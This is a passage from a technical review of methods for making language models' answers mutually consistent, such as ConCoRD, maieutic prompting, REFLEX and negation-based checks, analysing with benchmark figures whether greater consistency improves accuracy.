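These are large gains, but of the 1,000 answers that ConCoRD changed for Macaw-3B, 723 became right and 277 became wrong. The set-up also has a small flaw, because the converter's training data included half of the test statements with their correct answers. This probably helped little, since the converter only rephrased them.

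The second test used groups of related questions about pictures, such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?". The solver chose between the base model's two most likely answers to each question. Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6% for the LXMERT model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for ViLT, a stronger model. Always choosing the better of the two candidates would have given 82.4% and 88.2%, so ConCoRD achieved less than a third of the possible gain. In one failure, the base model gave a wrong answer with very high confidence, and the solver changed a correct answer to agree with it.

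The share of "perfectly consistent" groups also rose, from 36.0% to 40.9% for LXMERT and from 48.9% to 54.8% for ViLT. A group counts as perfectly consistent only if every answer in it is right. Mitchell and colleagues defend this definition by arguing that any wrong answer in these groups implies a contradiction somewhere. But the score is still a stricter measure of accuracy, so it can't show whether consistency and accuracy rise together.

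In the third test, on the Natural Questions benchmark, the solver received a sentence from a document that contained information about the answer, and had to treat it as true. For example, the base model's first choice for Australia's first capital was Canberra, but ConCoRD chose Melbourne after comparing the candidates with a sentence about Melbourne. For the largest base model, with three billion parameters, F1 (a measure of how many words an answer shares with the correct one) rose from 33.2 to 35.1. Always choosing the best available candidate would have scored 42.3. The test treated each question separately, so the gain came from agreement with a reliable source rather than from agreement among the model's answers.

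### Why did the hand-written rules score lower?

For Macaw-large, the hand-written rules scored 1.4 points higher than the NLI relations on consistency but 5.2 points lower on accuracy (F1). Mitchell and colleagues call this result surprising, and suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than rigidly following rules fixed in advance.

If they are right, the system that follows the rules less closely should be more accurate. This holds for Macaw-large but not for Macaw-3B, where the NLI system broke fewer of the hand-written rules that applied (5.3%, against 6.4% for the other system) and had the higher F1. The NLI system had never seen these rules, but the answer key came from them, so a system that gets the facts right will mostly obey them.

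The answer key's origin also weakens the explanation because rigid rules usually go wrong on exceptions, and this key generally marks exceptions the way the rules do. A system should therefore lose few points for ignoring them. Strict rules could still do harm by spreading the model's own mistakes. For example, if the model confidently classifies whales as fish, a rule that all fish have gills would lead to the false conclusion that whales have gills.

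A likelier explanation, in my absence of any direct test by the researchers, is coverage.

The researchers did not test this, but it is plausible. BeliefBank has about 150 test statements for each animal or plant, which form about 11,000 pairs, and the NLI model can find a relation in any pair. Calanzone and colleagues, using the same data, counted about 170,000 applications of the hand-written rules to 85 animals and plants, or about 2,000 for each. The exclusion rules cover only neighbouring categories, so they may not cover the claim that a poodle is a bathroom, while an NLI model can detect that this contradicts "a poodle is a dog". The consistency score would not reflect such a correction because it is based only on the hand-written rules.

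For Macaw-3B, the NLI relations lose their lead over the hand-written rules (F1 90.5) without the entailment correction (88.6) or with a different NLI model (89.2). The lead is more robust for Macaw-large, where F1 is still 90.9 without the correction. Mitchell and colleagues do not report whether they tuned β separately for the hand-written rules. If they did not, that could explain part of the gap.

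They tested contradictions and entailments separately. Macaw-large reached an F1 of 89.2 with contradictions alone but only 82.7 with entailments alone, slightly below its score without correction. This fits the earlier finding that exclusions are good at removing wrong yes answers. Macaw-3B, however, scored 91.7 with entailments alone and 86.5 with contradictions alone, so neither kind of relation is more useful in general.

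Like the hand-written rules, the NLI model brings in outside knowledge. Recognizing that a dog can't be a bathroom takes some knowledge of the world. ConCoRD's gains therefore don't show that a model can correct itself without outside knowledge.

### Relations from current models

ConCoRD needed a specialised NLI model, but general language models can now do the same job. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on entailment and contradiction between mathematical statements. The base version was right 83.3% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.2%. On everyday sentences, the base version missed some relations, but those it reported were usually right. Missed relations are less harmful than false ones in a system like ConCoRD, because a missed relation leaves an answer unchanged, while a false one may overturn a correct answer.

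Model judgements may sometimes be better than hand-made ones. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) compares ChatGPT 4's consistency ratings for 36 pairs of propositions with those a researcher made by hand in 1992. Where the two sets of ratings differed most, the paper describes the model's as more reasonable, but this judgement relies on the authors' common sense and a single set of propositions.

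Comparing statements two at a time has limits, however good each judgement is. To avoid them, Song and colleagues use a small model that reads the whole set of statements and gives it a single score. They train it on pairs of sets, one consistent and one inconsistent, and penalise it unless the inconsistent set scores higher by a fixed margin. The model detected inconsistent sets better than prompted GPT-4o, but it needs thousands of example sets for training.

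### Correcting bundles of related answers

The system of Salla and colleagues, described earlier, avoids pairwise comparison by checking all the answers together. Its full results cover five open models from 2024 and 2025, and allow a more direct test of whether consistency and accuracy rise together. These are averages over the five models:

| Method | Right answers | Contradiction-free sets |
|---|---|---|
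| Direct answers | 77% | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 81% | 56% |
| Majority of 20 samples | 83% | 59% |
| Solver check only | 79% | 84% |
| Solver check and revision | 82% | 91% |

Accuracy rose with consistency, but not in proportion. The solver check alone raised the share of consistent sets by 32 percentage points but accuracy by only 2. Majority voting raised accuracy by 6 points but removed few contradictions. Revision helped more than the check alone, especially when the model was shown which statements conflicted. In a separate comparison, showing the model the conflict gave 81% accuracy, compared with 79% for just asking it to try again.

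The check has a small effect because when a new answer contradicts the earlier ones, the system replaces it with "unknown", which removes the contradiction without finding the right answer. A model that answered "unknown" to everything would be perfectly consistent, like the model that denies everything. Salla and colleagues say that their gains don't come from this, because the share of "unknown" answers barely changed, from 18% to 19% for DeepSeek-R1. That is hard to reconcile with the 30-percentage-point increase in consistent sets that the check produced in the same comparison. With about five questions in each set, the check must have changed at least 6% of the answers. The comparison also lists DeepSeek-R1's starting accuracy as 68%, not 80%, with no explanation for the difference.

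Whether a repair produces correct answers depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with and whether the errors follow a pattern. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked twelve models to compare items in a list in pairs, for example which of two people was born first or which of two US states lies further east. Answers that put A before B, B before C and C before A form a contradictory loop. One of their repair methods puts the items in a single order that fits most of the answers, then reverses the rest.

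The repaired answers contain no loops but are not always close to the truth. GPT-4o's repaired map of the United States resembled the real one, with some states slightly out of place. The map from Qwen2-7B, whose answers had contradicted each other far more often, was close to random. Lin and colleagues also randomly reversed some of the comparisons derived from the states' true positions. A second repair method recovered the true order almost completely when there were few reversals.

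Random errors are easier to repair because they tend to conflict with the correct answers around them. Many of the models had trouble with negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°. A model that always got these the wrong way round would produce a mirror image of the country, with no contradiction for a repair to correct.

He and colleagues use newer models to repair lists of about 30 claims from different sources. A language model judges whether the whole list can be true together. If not, a search procedure tests smaller and smaller groups until it finds a minimal conflict, a group that becomes consistent if any one claim is removed. The system then deletes a few claims, enough to break every conflict found so far, and checks the list again.

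On claims that differ in small factual details, Claude Opus 4.6 scored an F1 of 61.1 when asked directly for the largest consistent part of the list, and 97.6 with the search. The direct method scored lower mainly because it discarded many claims that were not in conflict. On a second dataset, with more obvious conflicts, asking directly was slightly better (98.9 against 96.4).

These scores do not measure factual accuracy. If two claims conflict, deleting either one counts as a correct repair, even if the false claim stays in the list. The method gives every claim equal weight, so it has no basis for keeping the true one. He et al. warn that consistent claims can still be false and that automatic deletion could suppress valid minority evidence. They suggest giving less reliable claims a lower weight, which would make the method more like ConCoRD.

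Retrieved evidence can also help decide between conflicting claims. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) splits a long answer into short statements, retrieves documents about each, and builds a factor graph much like ConCoRD's. Each statement starts with a probability of 0.5 and each document with a high one, such as 0.99. In the paper's example, one document supports a statement with a confidence of 0.8 and another contradicts it with 0.9, which gives the statement a probability of 0.32. Adding a third document that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59. *FactCorrector* (2026) uses a similar graph to correct long answers. FactReasoner's graph has no direct links between the answer's statements, so any gain in accuracy comes from the documents and not from making those statements consistent with each other.

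## What if the model writes its own reasons and constraints?

BeliefBank's rules came from people, and ConCoRD's came from a second model. A language model can also give reasons for its own answers, and each reason is a new statement that may support or contradict an answer. Maieutic prompting (2022) and REFLEX (2023) use these reasons to find and repair contradictions. Maieutic prompting made GPT-3 far more accurate, while REFLEX made a different model much more consistent but hardly more accurate.

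Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, named their method after Socrates' way of questioning people to expose their contradictions. They had checked GPT-3's explanations for 100 questions by hand and found that often the explanation did not lead to the answer, or GPT-3 rejected an explanation it had just written. GPT-3 also accepted both that one comes before zero and that one comes after zero. Asking a model to explain itself before it answers is risky if the answer depends on a single bad explanation. Maieutic prompting instead collects several explanations, on the assumption that some are wrong.

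### Reasons for and against

The method first prompts the model for a reason why the claim is true and a reason why it is false, whichever answer the model would have chosen. For the claim that war cannot have a tie, one prompt ends with "True, because" and the other with "False, because". GPT-3 completed the first by writing that a war always has a victor and a loser.

The next step is to ask the model whether each reason is true and whether its negation is true. The negation can simply be the same sentence with "It is wrong to say that" in front. If the two answers are opposite, the reason has what Jung and colleagues call logical integrity. A reason that the model labels false also has it if the model labels the negation true. Logical integrity therefore means only that the model's two answers are consistent, not that the reason is true.

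If a reason passes this test, the method generates no further reasons for or against it. If a reason fails, because the model gives the same answer to the reason and its negation, the method generates reasons for and against it and tests those as well. This builds a tree with the original claim at the top. In the main experiments, the tree had two levels, with three reasons on each side of the claim and one on each side of every reason that failed. The tree therefore had at most 18 statements below the claim, 6 on the first level and 12 on the second. Finally, the method removes branches that never reached a statement with logical integrity.

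### Is Captain Kirk in *Star Wars*?

The solver needs a weight for each belief at the end of a branch and for each link between a reason and the claim above it. The weight of a belief in a statement E compares how readily the model accepts E and its negation:

w = (p(true | E) − p(true | not E)) ÷ (p(true | E) + p(true | not E))

Here p(true | E) is the probability that the model answers "true" when asked about E. If the model rejects E, the formula gives a negative number, and its size can serve as the weight of the negation.

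Jung and colleagues give the example claim that Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*. When asked why this is false, the model writes that Captain Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*. Suppose the model answers "true" to this reason with probability 0.9 and to its negation with probability 0.1. The reason's weight is then (0.9 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8.

The link is the rule "if Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*, he is not part of *Star Wars*". Its weight depends on how much more likely the model is to write "Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*" when asked why the claim "Kirk is part of *Star Wars*" is false than when asked why it is true. If it is three times as likely, the weight is 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75.

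Now suppose that the model's reason *for* the claim is that Captain Kirk commands a starship. It answers "true" to this with probability 0.8 and to the negation with probability 0.2, so the belief has a weight of 0.6. The model would write this sentence almost as readily as a reason against the claim, so its link has a weight of only 0.55. These are the four cheapest assignments:

| Kirk is in *Star Wars* | He is in *Star Trek* | He commands a starship | What it breaks | Cost |
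|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | true | the link from "starship" to *Star Wars* | **0.55** |
| false | true | false | the belief about the starship | 0.60 |
| true | true | true | the link from *Star Trek* to "not *Star Wars*" | 0.75 |
| true | false | true | the belief about *Star Trek* | 0.80 |

The solver picks the first row, so it rejects the claim and keeps both reasons, which are true. Unlike BeliefBank and ConCoRD, maieutic prompting gives no weight to the model's direct answer to the original question and derives the answer entirely from the reasons.

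The links are the weak point. If the starship belief and its link both had a weight of 0.9, the penalty would be 0.9 for rejecting the claim and only 0.75 for accepting it, so the solver would accept the claim that Kirk is in *Star Wars*. Both reasons would still be true, so the mistake would come from the link. Its weight measures how readily the model offers a sentence as a reason, not whether the claim follows from that sentence.

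For their main experiments, Jung and colleagues therefore replaced these links with relations from a small NLI model, each with a weight of 1. The NLI model can also compare reasons on different branches. In the example, it would probably find no relation between commanding a starship and being in *Star Wars*, so the bad link would disappear.

### What the GPT-3 experiments found

The main tests used true-or-false questions. CSQA 2.0 contains commonsense questions designed to mislead language models, and CREAK combines common sense with facts about particular people and things. All the methods in the table used the same version of GPT-3 and the same six worked examples.

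| Method | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.1% | 60.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 59.6% | 64.8% |
| Majority of 20 samples | 60.8% | 70.5% |
| Writing down relevant knowledge first | 59.7% | 75.4% |
| Maieutic prompting | 69.5% | 85.2% |

These gains of about 9 and 10 points over the next-best method were very large for 2022. Jung and colleagues chose their settings on these same questions, but the method did about as well on separate test questions (68.3% and 85.3%). The gain was smaller on StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Maieutic prompting got 60.7% of them right, compared with 58.2% for step-by-step reasoning.

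Jung and colleagues examined where the gain came from on a third set of commonsense questions, Com2Sense.

| Version | Accuracy on Com2Sense |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.1% |
| Majority of 20 samples | 61.4% |
| Maieutic prompting with one level of reasons | 61.3% |
| With the model's own links, no NLI model | 65.6% |
| Without telling the model which answer to defend | 68.4% |
| Full method | 72.5% |

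Adding a second level to the tree made the largest difference. With only one level, the method did no better than a majority vote, possibly because many first-level reasons failed the integrity test and the method had to discard them. Adding a third level did not help, nor did generating more than three reasons per side. Jung and colleagues suggest that deeper reasons drift off topic and additional ones repeat each other.

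The NLI model added almost 7 points. It was trained on sentence pairs labelled by people, so the headline results depend partly on human labels. When the method uses GPT-3 alone, its gain over a majority vote falls from 11 points to 4. This set has only 402 questions, so 4 points is about 17 questions.

The solver's contribution is unknown because no version kept the tree and the NLI model but chose the answer more simply, for example by counting the reasons on each side. Much of the improvement may have come from asking GPT-3 more questions and ignoring the replies on which it contradicted itself, and making the remaining statements agree may have added little.

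The method could also give wrong answers supported by true statements. Six experts reviewed the reasons the solver had accepted for 50 questions the method got wrong. All the reasons were factual in 42% of these cases, and all pointed towards the correct answer in 23%. Jung and colleagues add that many of these questions had no clear-cut answer.

### How REFLEX builds a belief graph

Kassner and colleagues introduced REFLEX in *Language Models with Rationality*, the 2023 paper discussed earlier. They criticise maieutic prompting for never checking with the model whether its reasons imply the claim. REFLEX queries the model about every statement and every rule. It also lets several statements jointly imply a conclusion, as most explanations do. For example, it takes both "a giraffe is a mammal" and "mammals give live birth" to show that giraffes give live birth.

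To answer a multiple-choice question, REFLEX first turns each option into a statement, such as "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth". Next, it uses backward chaining, in which the model writes premises that would together imply each statement, then premises for those premises, up to five levels deep. The system asks the model whether each premise is true and whether each rule holds, meaning that its premises imply its conclusion. The weights are the model's confidence in its answers, after some rescaling.

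The system also adds the negation of each statement and links the two with an exclusive-or (XOR) rule, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Two more rules cover the answer options. The first is that at least one option must be true, and the solver cannot break it. The second is that at most one should be true, but the solver can break it by accepting a penalty, because some questions have several acceptable answers.

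Kassner and colleagues call the resulting network a belief graph. It averaged over 350 statements and 80 constraints per question, and a MaxSAT solver handled all the answer options at once in less than a thousandth of a second. Building the graph was much slower. Each call to the model took about two seconds, so a question would take several minutes if the calls ran one after another.

One multiple-choice question is whether heating ice changes its chemical make-up, leaves a puddle, or makes it even colder. The model initially rejected all three options. But it accepted that heating ice melts it, that melting ice produces a puddle, and that these two statements imply that heating ice leaves a puddle. It also rejected the statement that heating ice will not leave a puddle. The smallest change that made these judgments consistent was to accept the puddle option, which was correct.

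### More consistent, about as accurate

The underlying model was Entailer, which has 11 billion parameters and whose developers had trained it to answer questions and to write and check explanations of this kind. These are the test results:

| Dataset | Questions | Consistency, Entailer alone | Consistency, with REFLEX | Accuracy, Entailer alone | Accuracy, with REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
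| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Across all three datasets, REFLEX got about five more answers right out of 1,623 questions. Accuracy rose more, from 78.6% to 81.8%, on the EntailmentBank questions that Kassner and colleagues had used to tune its settings, but most of that gain disappeared on new questions from the same dataset.

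One reason may be that most of the contradictions REFLEX removed had little to do with the answer. On the tuning questions, it raised consistency from 87.5% to 96.1%. When Kassner and colleagues hid the rules that came from the model's explanations, leaving only the links to negations and the rules about the options, consistency still reached 93.8%. So nearly three quarters of the gain didn't depend on the explanations. If a model accepts both "ice is a solid" and "ice is not a solid", rejecting the second makes it more consistent but may have no effect on its answer about puddles.

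REFLEX can also resolve a contradiction by deleting the rule. After the solver finishes, the system removes every rule that the final beliefs break, so what remains is fully consistent by construction. This is sensible when the model wrote a bad rule. But if the rule was right and the belief was wrong, the system deletes the correct rule and keeps the false belief, and the result is still fully consistent.

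Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the model had failed to generate an important rule. For example, it answered that a human cannot survive the loss of a lung, because it had not generated the rule that people can live with only one. In another 30%, the model assigned high confidence to false statements, and the solver did not correct them. In one case, the model assigned high confidence to the statements that river deltas are a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir can always provide fresh water. The solver therefore accepted that river deltas can always provide fresh water, which overturned a correct answer.

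About 10% of the errors involved bad rules that the model still rated as true. In one case, it inferred that spiders catch their prey with trickery, because some animals do and spiders are animals. Asking the model to check its own rule doesn't help if it repeats the mistake when checking. Some of the remaining errors came from ambiguous statements and questions with more than one valid answer.

### Why did only one method raise accuracy?

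Nobody has compared maieutic prompting and REFLEX on the same model and questions, so any explanation of their different results is partly a guess. The clearest difference is how accurate the models were to begin with. Maieutic prompting was applied to GPT-3, whose direct answers to true-or-false questions were 54% to 60% right, not far above guessing. But GPT-3 could write and recognise relevant facts that it failed to use when answering directly, so almost any procedure that made it use them was likely to help. REFLEX was applied to Entailer, which had already been trained to connect answers with explanations and got 74% to 80% of the multiple-choice questions right.

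Whether following its own arguments makes a model more accurate depends on how accurate it already is, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an argument has two premises and a rule that links them to the conclusion, and each of the three is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right about 51% of the time. If an argument with at least one error still leads to the right answer half the time, arguments lead to the right answer about 76% of the time overall. Following them would greatly improve a model that answers 58% of questions correctly, but would make a model that answers 80% correctly slightly worse.

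Several such arguments could still outweigh a direct answer that is right 80% of the time. But in REFLEX the same model writes the premises, judges them and judges the rules, so its errors are unlikely to be independent, and the arguments add less evidence than their number suggests. Maieutic prompting used a separately trained NLI model, although it still achieved a smaller gain without one.

The question format can also affect whether better consistency improves accuracy. For multiple-choice questions, Kassner and colleagues took the option with Entailer's highest confidence as its answer. Entailer could therefore rate two incompatible options as true and still be marked correct, if it was more confident in the right one. Removing that contradiction would improve its consistency but not its accuracy. In a true-or-false test, the model has no other options to compare.

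Maieutic prompting ignores the model's direct answer, while REFLEX gives it a weight. Ignoring the direct answer does little harm when it is close to a guess, but discards good evidence when the model is stronger.

### Similar methods with stronger models

Later experiments have tested this last point with more capable models. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) also had a model write an argument for and an argument against a claim, and then score both between 0 and 1, but they used a formula instead of a solver. The claim starts with a score v, and the supporting and attacking arguments have scores s and a. If s is higher than a, the claim's score rises to v + (1 − v)(s − a). If s is lower, the claim's score falls to v − v(a − s). The system accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5.

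For the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, the supporting argument scored 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. A claim that starts at 0.5 would rise to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575, so the system would accept it. The formula combines the arguments' scores but doesn't require the accepted statements to be consistent, so the method is looser than maieutic prompting.

Freedman and colleagues compared a neutral starting score of 0.5 with the model's own estimate of how likely the claim was. The neutral score is like maieutic prompting in that only the arguments decide the answer. These are the results for their strongest models, with one argument on each side:

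| Model and claims | Direct answer | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, model's estimate as start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, multi-step questions | 77% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 74% | 83% |

With a neutral start, the arguments worsened every result by up to 12 points. Starting from the model's estimate recovered most of the loss but beat the direct answer on only one of the four tests.

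In *ART*, Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a model judge which of two opposing arguments was stronger, and adjusted the scores accordingly. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested, still did worse with arguments than with direct answers on all three sets of claims (for example, 75.8% against 81.0% on StrategyQA). Llama 3.1 8B improved from 58.2% to 71.4% on StrategyQA when the 70B model judged its arguments, but only to 59.2% when it judged them itself. Most of that improvement therefore came from the stronger judge, much as part of GPT-3's improvement came from the NLI model. The 8B model scored higher still, 73.6%, when it reasoned step by step without a judge.

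A newer model gave a similar result. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode off, on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates, court cases and online discussions. Freedman and colleagues' method, with a neutral starting score, got 65.7% right, compared with 74.4% for direct answers. Han and colleagues' own version, which wrote arguments from each speaker's point of view and took its starting score from a second model, got 78.4%. The second model alone got 77.0%, and Han and colleagues' version fell to 74.8% with a neutral starting score. When the second model was at least 80% confident, adding arguments corrected 25 errors but introduced 33. The questions are about who won an argument rather than who was right, so they are an imperfect test of factual accuracy.

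Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *GraphEvoResearcher*, isolated the effect of repairing contradictions. Their system has DeepSeek's chat model write its reasoning as a graph and mark which steps support or contradict each other. It scored 98%, 92% and 82% on three sets of 50 mathematics and logic questions, compared with 76%, 68% and 74% for single direct answers. But when Liu and colleagues reran the system on the same stored replies with contradiction repair on and off, it got exactly the same questions right. They attribute the improvement over direct answers to making the model go over each question a second time. Taking two step-by-step samples did almost as well, with 98%, 90% and 82%.

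Part of the reason was a defect in the program, which recorded the contradictions but never used them to choose an answer. Liu and colleagues fixed this, but the repair step then ran on only 4% of questions and corrected only one logic answer. It also ran on only 4% of a set of 100 questions that required combining facts from several passages, where they had expected more conflicts. The model often changed its answer between steps without marking a contradiction, and a system that relies on the model to mark contradictions can't repair the unmarked ones.

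Nobody seems to have published a test of maieutic prompting or REFLEX on a reasoning model. These models still contradict themselves. Lin and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 ten facts about a family of eleven, and it concluded that one member was both a great-grandfather and a grandmother. When it compared the dates of historical figures from the distant past, almost 10% of its answers would have had to be reversed to fit them all into a single order. But a reasoning model may already weigh reasons for and against an answer without being told to, so a separate procedure might help less.

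These methods are also useful apart from accuracy, because they show which statements an answer depends on. In Freedman and colleagues' system, a user who thinks an argument is weak can lower its score, and the formula guarantees that the verdict won't move in the wrong direction. In one case, the system wrongly rejected a claim, and lowering the score of a fallacious argument against it from 0.9 to 0.5 reversed the verdict.

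Training may reduce the loss of accuracy that comes with such explanations. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write and score arguments so that the formula's verdict matches the correct label of true, false or uncertain. On two sets of claims, the trained models did better than earlier argument-based methods and were competitive with models that predict the label directly. But this training requires claims with known answers, whereas maieutic prompting and REFLEX needed labelled questions only to choose their settings.

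## What does checking a claim against its negation achieve?

A claim and its negation cannot both be true. Applying this constraint requires no list of rules or knowledge of the subject, since anyone can form a negation by adding "not". Maieutic prompting used it to decide which reasons to keep, and other researchers have used it to look for signs of truth in a model's internal activity. Like the other constraints, it doesn't show which of two conflicting answers is wrong, and a model can satisfy it by never giving a definite answer.

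### Asking the question both ways

*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction method based on this one constraint, called Consistency-Guided Decoding with Proof-Driven Disambiguation (CGD-PD). It applies to questions where the model must label a hypothesis "true" if the premises imply it, "false" if they imply its negation, and "unknown" if they imply neither. For example, given that all mammals are warm-blooded, that no reptiles are, and that a gecko is a reptile, the hypothesis "a gecko is a mammal" is false. Given only that Maria is a student and that some students study every night, "Maria studies every night" is unknown.

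The label of a hypothesis fixes the label of its negation. If one is true the other is false, and if one is unknown so is the other. CGD-PD uses this as follows:

1. The model labels the hypothesis and its negation in separate calls. If one label is "true" and the other "false", the method returns the hypothesis's label and stops.
2. Wherever the model answered "unknown", the method asks again. The new prompt tells the model to name the missing premise if it still cannot decide.
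3. If only one side now has a definite label, that label settles both. For example, if the model labels "a gecko is not a mammal" true and "a gecko is a mammal" unknown, the method returns "false".
4. If both sides are still unknown, the method asks two yes-or-no questions: do the premises imply the hypothesis, and do they imply its negation? One yes and one no settle the label. Any other combination leaves it unknown.
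5. If the model labels both sides true, or both false, a final prompt shows it the conflicting labels and asks it to choose.

There is no solver and there are no weights, so the same model that caused the contradiction also repairs it.

Huang and colleagues tested the models on 204 problems from FOLIO, a collection of short stories with hypotheses to judge. They gave the models FOLIO's translations of the stories into logical formulas, which made the negations unambiguous. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

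| Model | Method | Right answers | "Unknown" answers | "Unknown" when the premises settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | One call | 63.7% | 57.4% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | CGD-PD | 68.1% | 53.9% | 36.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One call | 42.2% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CGD-PD | 49.0% | 58.8% | 53.3% |

Claude got 42% of these problems right, not far above the roughly 34% it would get by answering "unknown" every time. Huang and colleagues attribute the low score partly to the strict answer format and do not present it as the best Claude can do.

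CGD-PD changed 34 of Claude's answers, all from "unknown" to a definite label. Of these, 22 went from wrong to right, 8 went from right to wrong because the premises did leave the question open, and 4 were wrong before and after. For GPT-5.2, it changed 15 answers and got 9 more problems right overall, with no loss of accuracy on the open questions.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from consistency. The method used its maximum of six calls on 54% of the problems for GPT-5.2 and 61% for Claude, which happens only when the model twice answers "unknown" to both the claim and its negation. Those answers do not contradict each other, so any improvement on those problems came from asking a narrower question. Huang and colleagues did not record which step produced each correction or compare CGD-PD with a majority vote over the same number of calls. Extra calls alone may not be enough,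 though. On 500 other problems, an early version that made three calls and had no yes-or-no questions scored 63.2%, the same as a single call.

Huang and colleagues warn that "consistency is not the same as truth". If a model labels "a gecko is a mammal" true and its negation false, CGD-PD accepts the wrong answer at the first step and makes no further queries.

Models often mishandle the word "not" in ordinary language, a difficulty that using formulas avoided. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the first question correctly, it often gave the same answer to the second. GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Among the open models, the mistake was more common when the model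 was more confident in its original answer. True-or-false questions about a negated statement may well be easier, but two contradictory answers may still mean only that the model misread one of the questions.

### Consistency by refusing to commit

Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, measure how far a model avoids contradiction by not taking a position. They ask whether the premises imply a claim and, separately, whether they imply its negation, and each time they read off the probability the model gives to "yes". The commitment score is the sum of the two:

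c = p(claim) + p(negation)

Premises that are consistent cannot imply both, so Mohammad and Hasan count any excess of c over 1 as a violation. They treat the model as giving a definite answer if one of the two probabilities is at least 0.6 and exceeds the other by at least 0.1. Otherwise the answer is "uncertain". Here are three models with invented probabilities for the claim that a gecko is a mammal, which the premises above show to be false:

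| Model | p(claim) | p(negation) | c | Violation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | false |
| Abstaining | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | uncertain |
| Contradictory | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.70 | 0.70 | true |

The first two models have the same violation score, although only the first answers the question. The commitment score, c, distinguishes them but does not detect errors, because swapping the probabilities that the first model assigns to the claim and its negation would reverse its answer and leave c unchanged.

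Mohammad and Hasan tested four small open models on FOLIO, this time in ordinary English. Qwen2.5-3B had by far the lowest average violation, 0.025, but its average commitment score was only 0.115 and it gave a definite answer to just 7.4% of the problems. The even smaller TinyLlama gave a definite answer to 79% of them, but its probabilities added up to more than 1 on every problem and only 35% of its definite answers were right. Ranking the models by contradictions alone would put Qwen2.5-3B first, even though the two had similar accuracy (38% and 34%).

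Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives Qwen2.5-3B's largest violation as 0.245, but violations occur on only 6.4% of problems and would need to average about 0.39 to produce the reported mean. Errors of this size would not eliminate the difference between the two models.

A low commitment score can also be correct. The premises about Maria imply neither that she studies every night nor that she doesn't, so the right answer to both questions is no, and c should be close to 0. About a third of the FOLIO problems are like this. But Qwen2.5-3B withheld a definite answer almost as often when the premises settled the question (92% to 94% of the time) as when they did not (97%), so it was often wrong to withhold one.

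Newer models can show the same pattern. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used problems where exactly one of three labels applies, so either "the label is X" or "the label is not X" must be true, with no third option of "unknown". They tested Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode off. Judged by its next-word probabilities, the model answered no to both statements in 196 of 480 pairs and yes to both in 4. When asked to write its probabilities down, it leaned towards yes to both in 47 pairs and no to both in 10. Whether the model looked evasive or contradictory therefore depended on how its answers were read.

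Not every model has this problem. An earlier study cited in the paper found GPT-5 almost perfectly coherent on claims and their negations. But coherent probabilities can still be useless. A model that always gave 1/3 to "the label is X" and 2/3 to "the label is not X" would pass every check in the paper, even though its probabilities would be the same for every problem.

### Containing contradictions instead of removing them

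The methods described so far all try to remove contradictions. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) instead keep them and limit what can be inferred from them.

In ordinary logic, a single contradiction makes everything provable. Suppose a store of beliefs contains both "Valium is addictive" and "Valium is not addictive". The first belief implies that either Valium is addictive or penguins can fly. The second rules out that Valium is addictive, so penguins can fly. A paraconsistent logic blocks arguments like this. It allows a claim to be both true and false, so the falsity of "Valium is addictive" no longer rules out its truth, and it doesn't follow that penguins can fly.

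Allen and colleagues test a model's judgment of a claim by asking whether it can verify the claim and, separately, whether it can refute it. They ask each question three times and take the majority answer. The table shows the four main results, and its last column shows how often each occurred when GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick judged proposed answers to factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Half of the proposed answers were correct.

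| Verified | Refuted | Status of the claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true | 23% |
| no | yes | false | 36% |
| yes | yes | contradictory (a "glut") | 31% |
| no | no | undecided (a "gap") | 11% |

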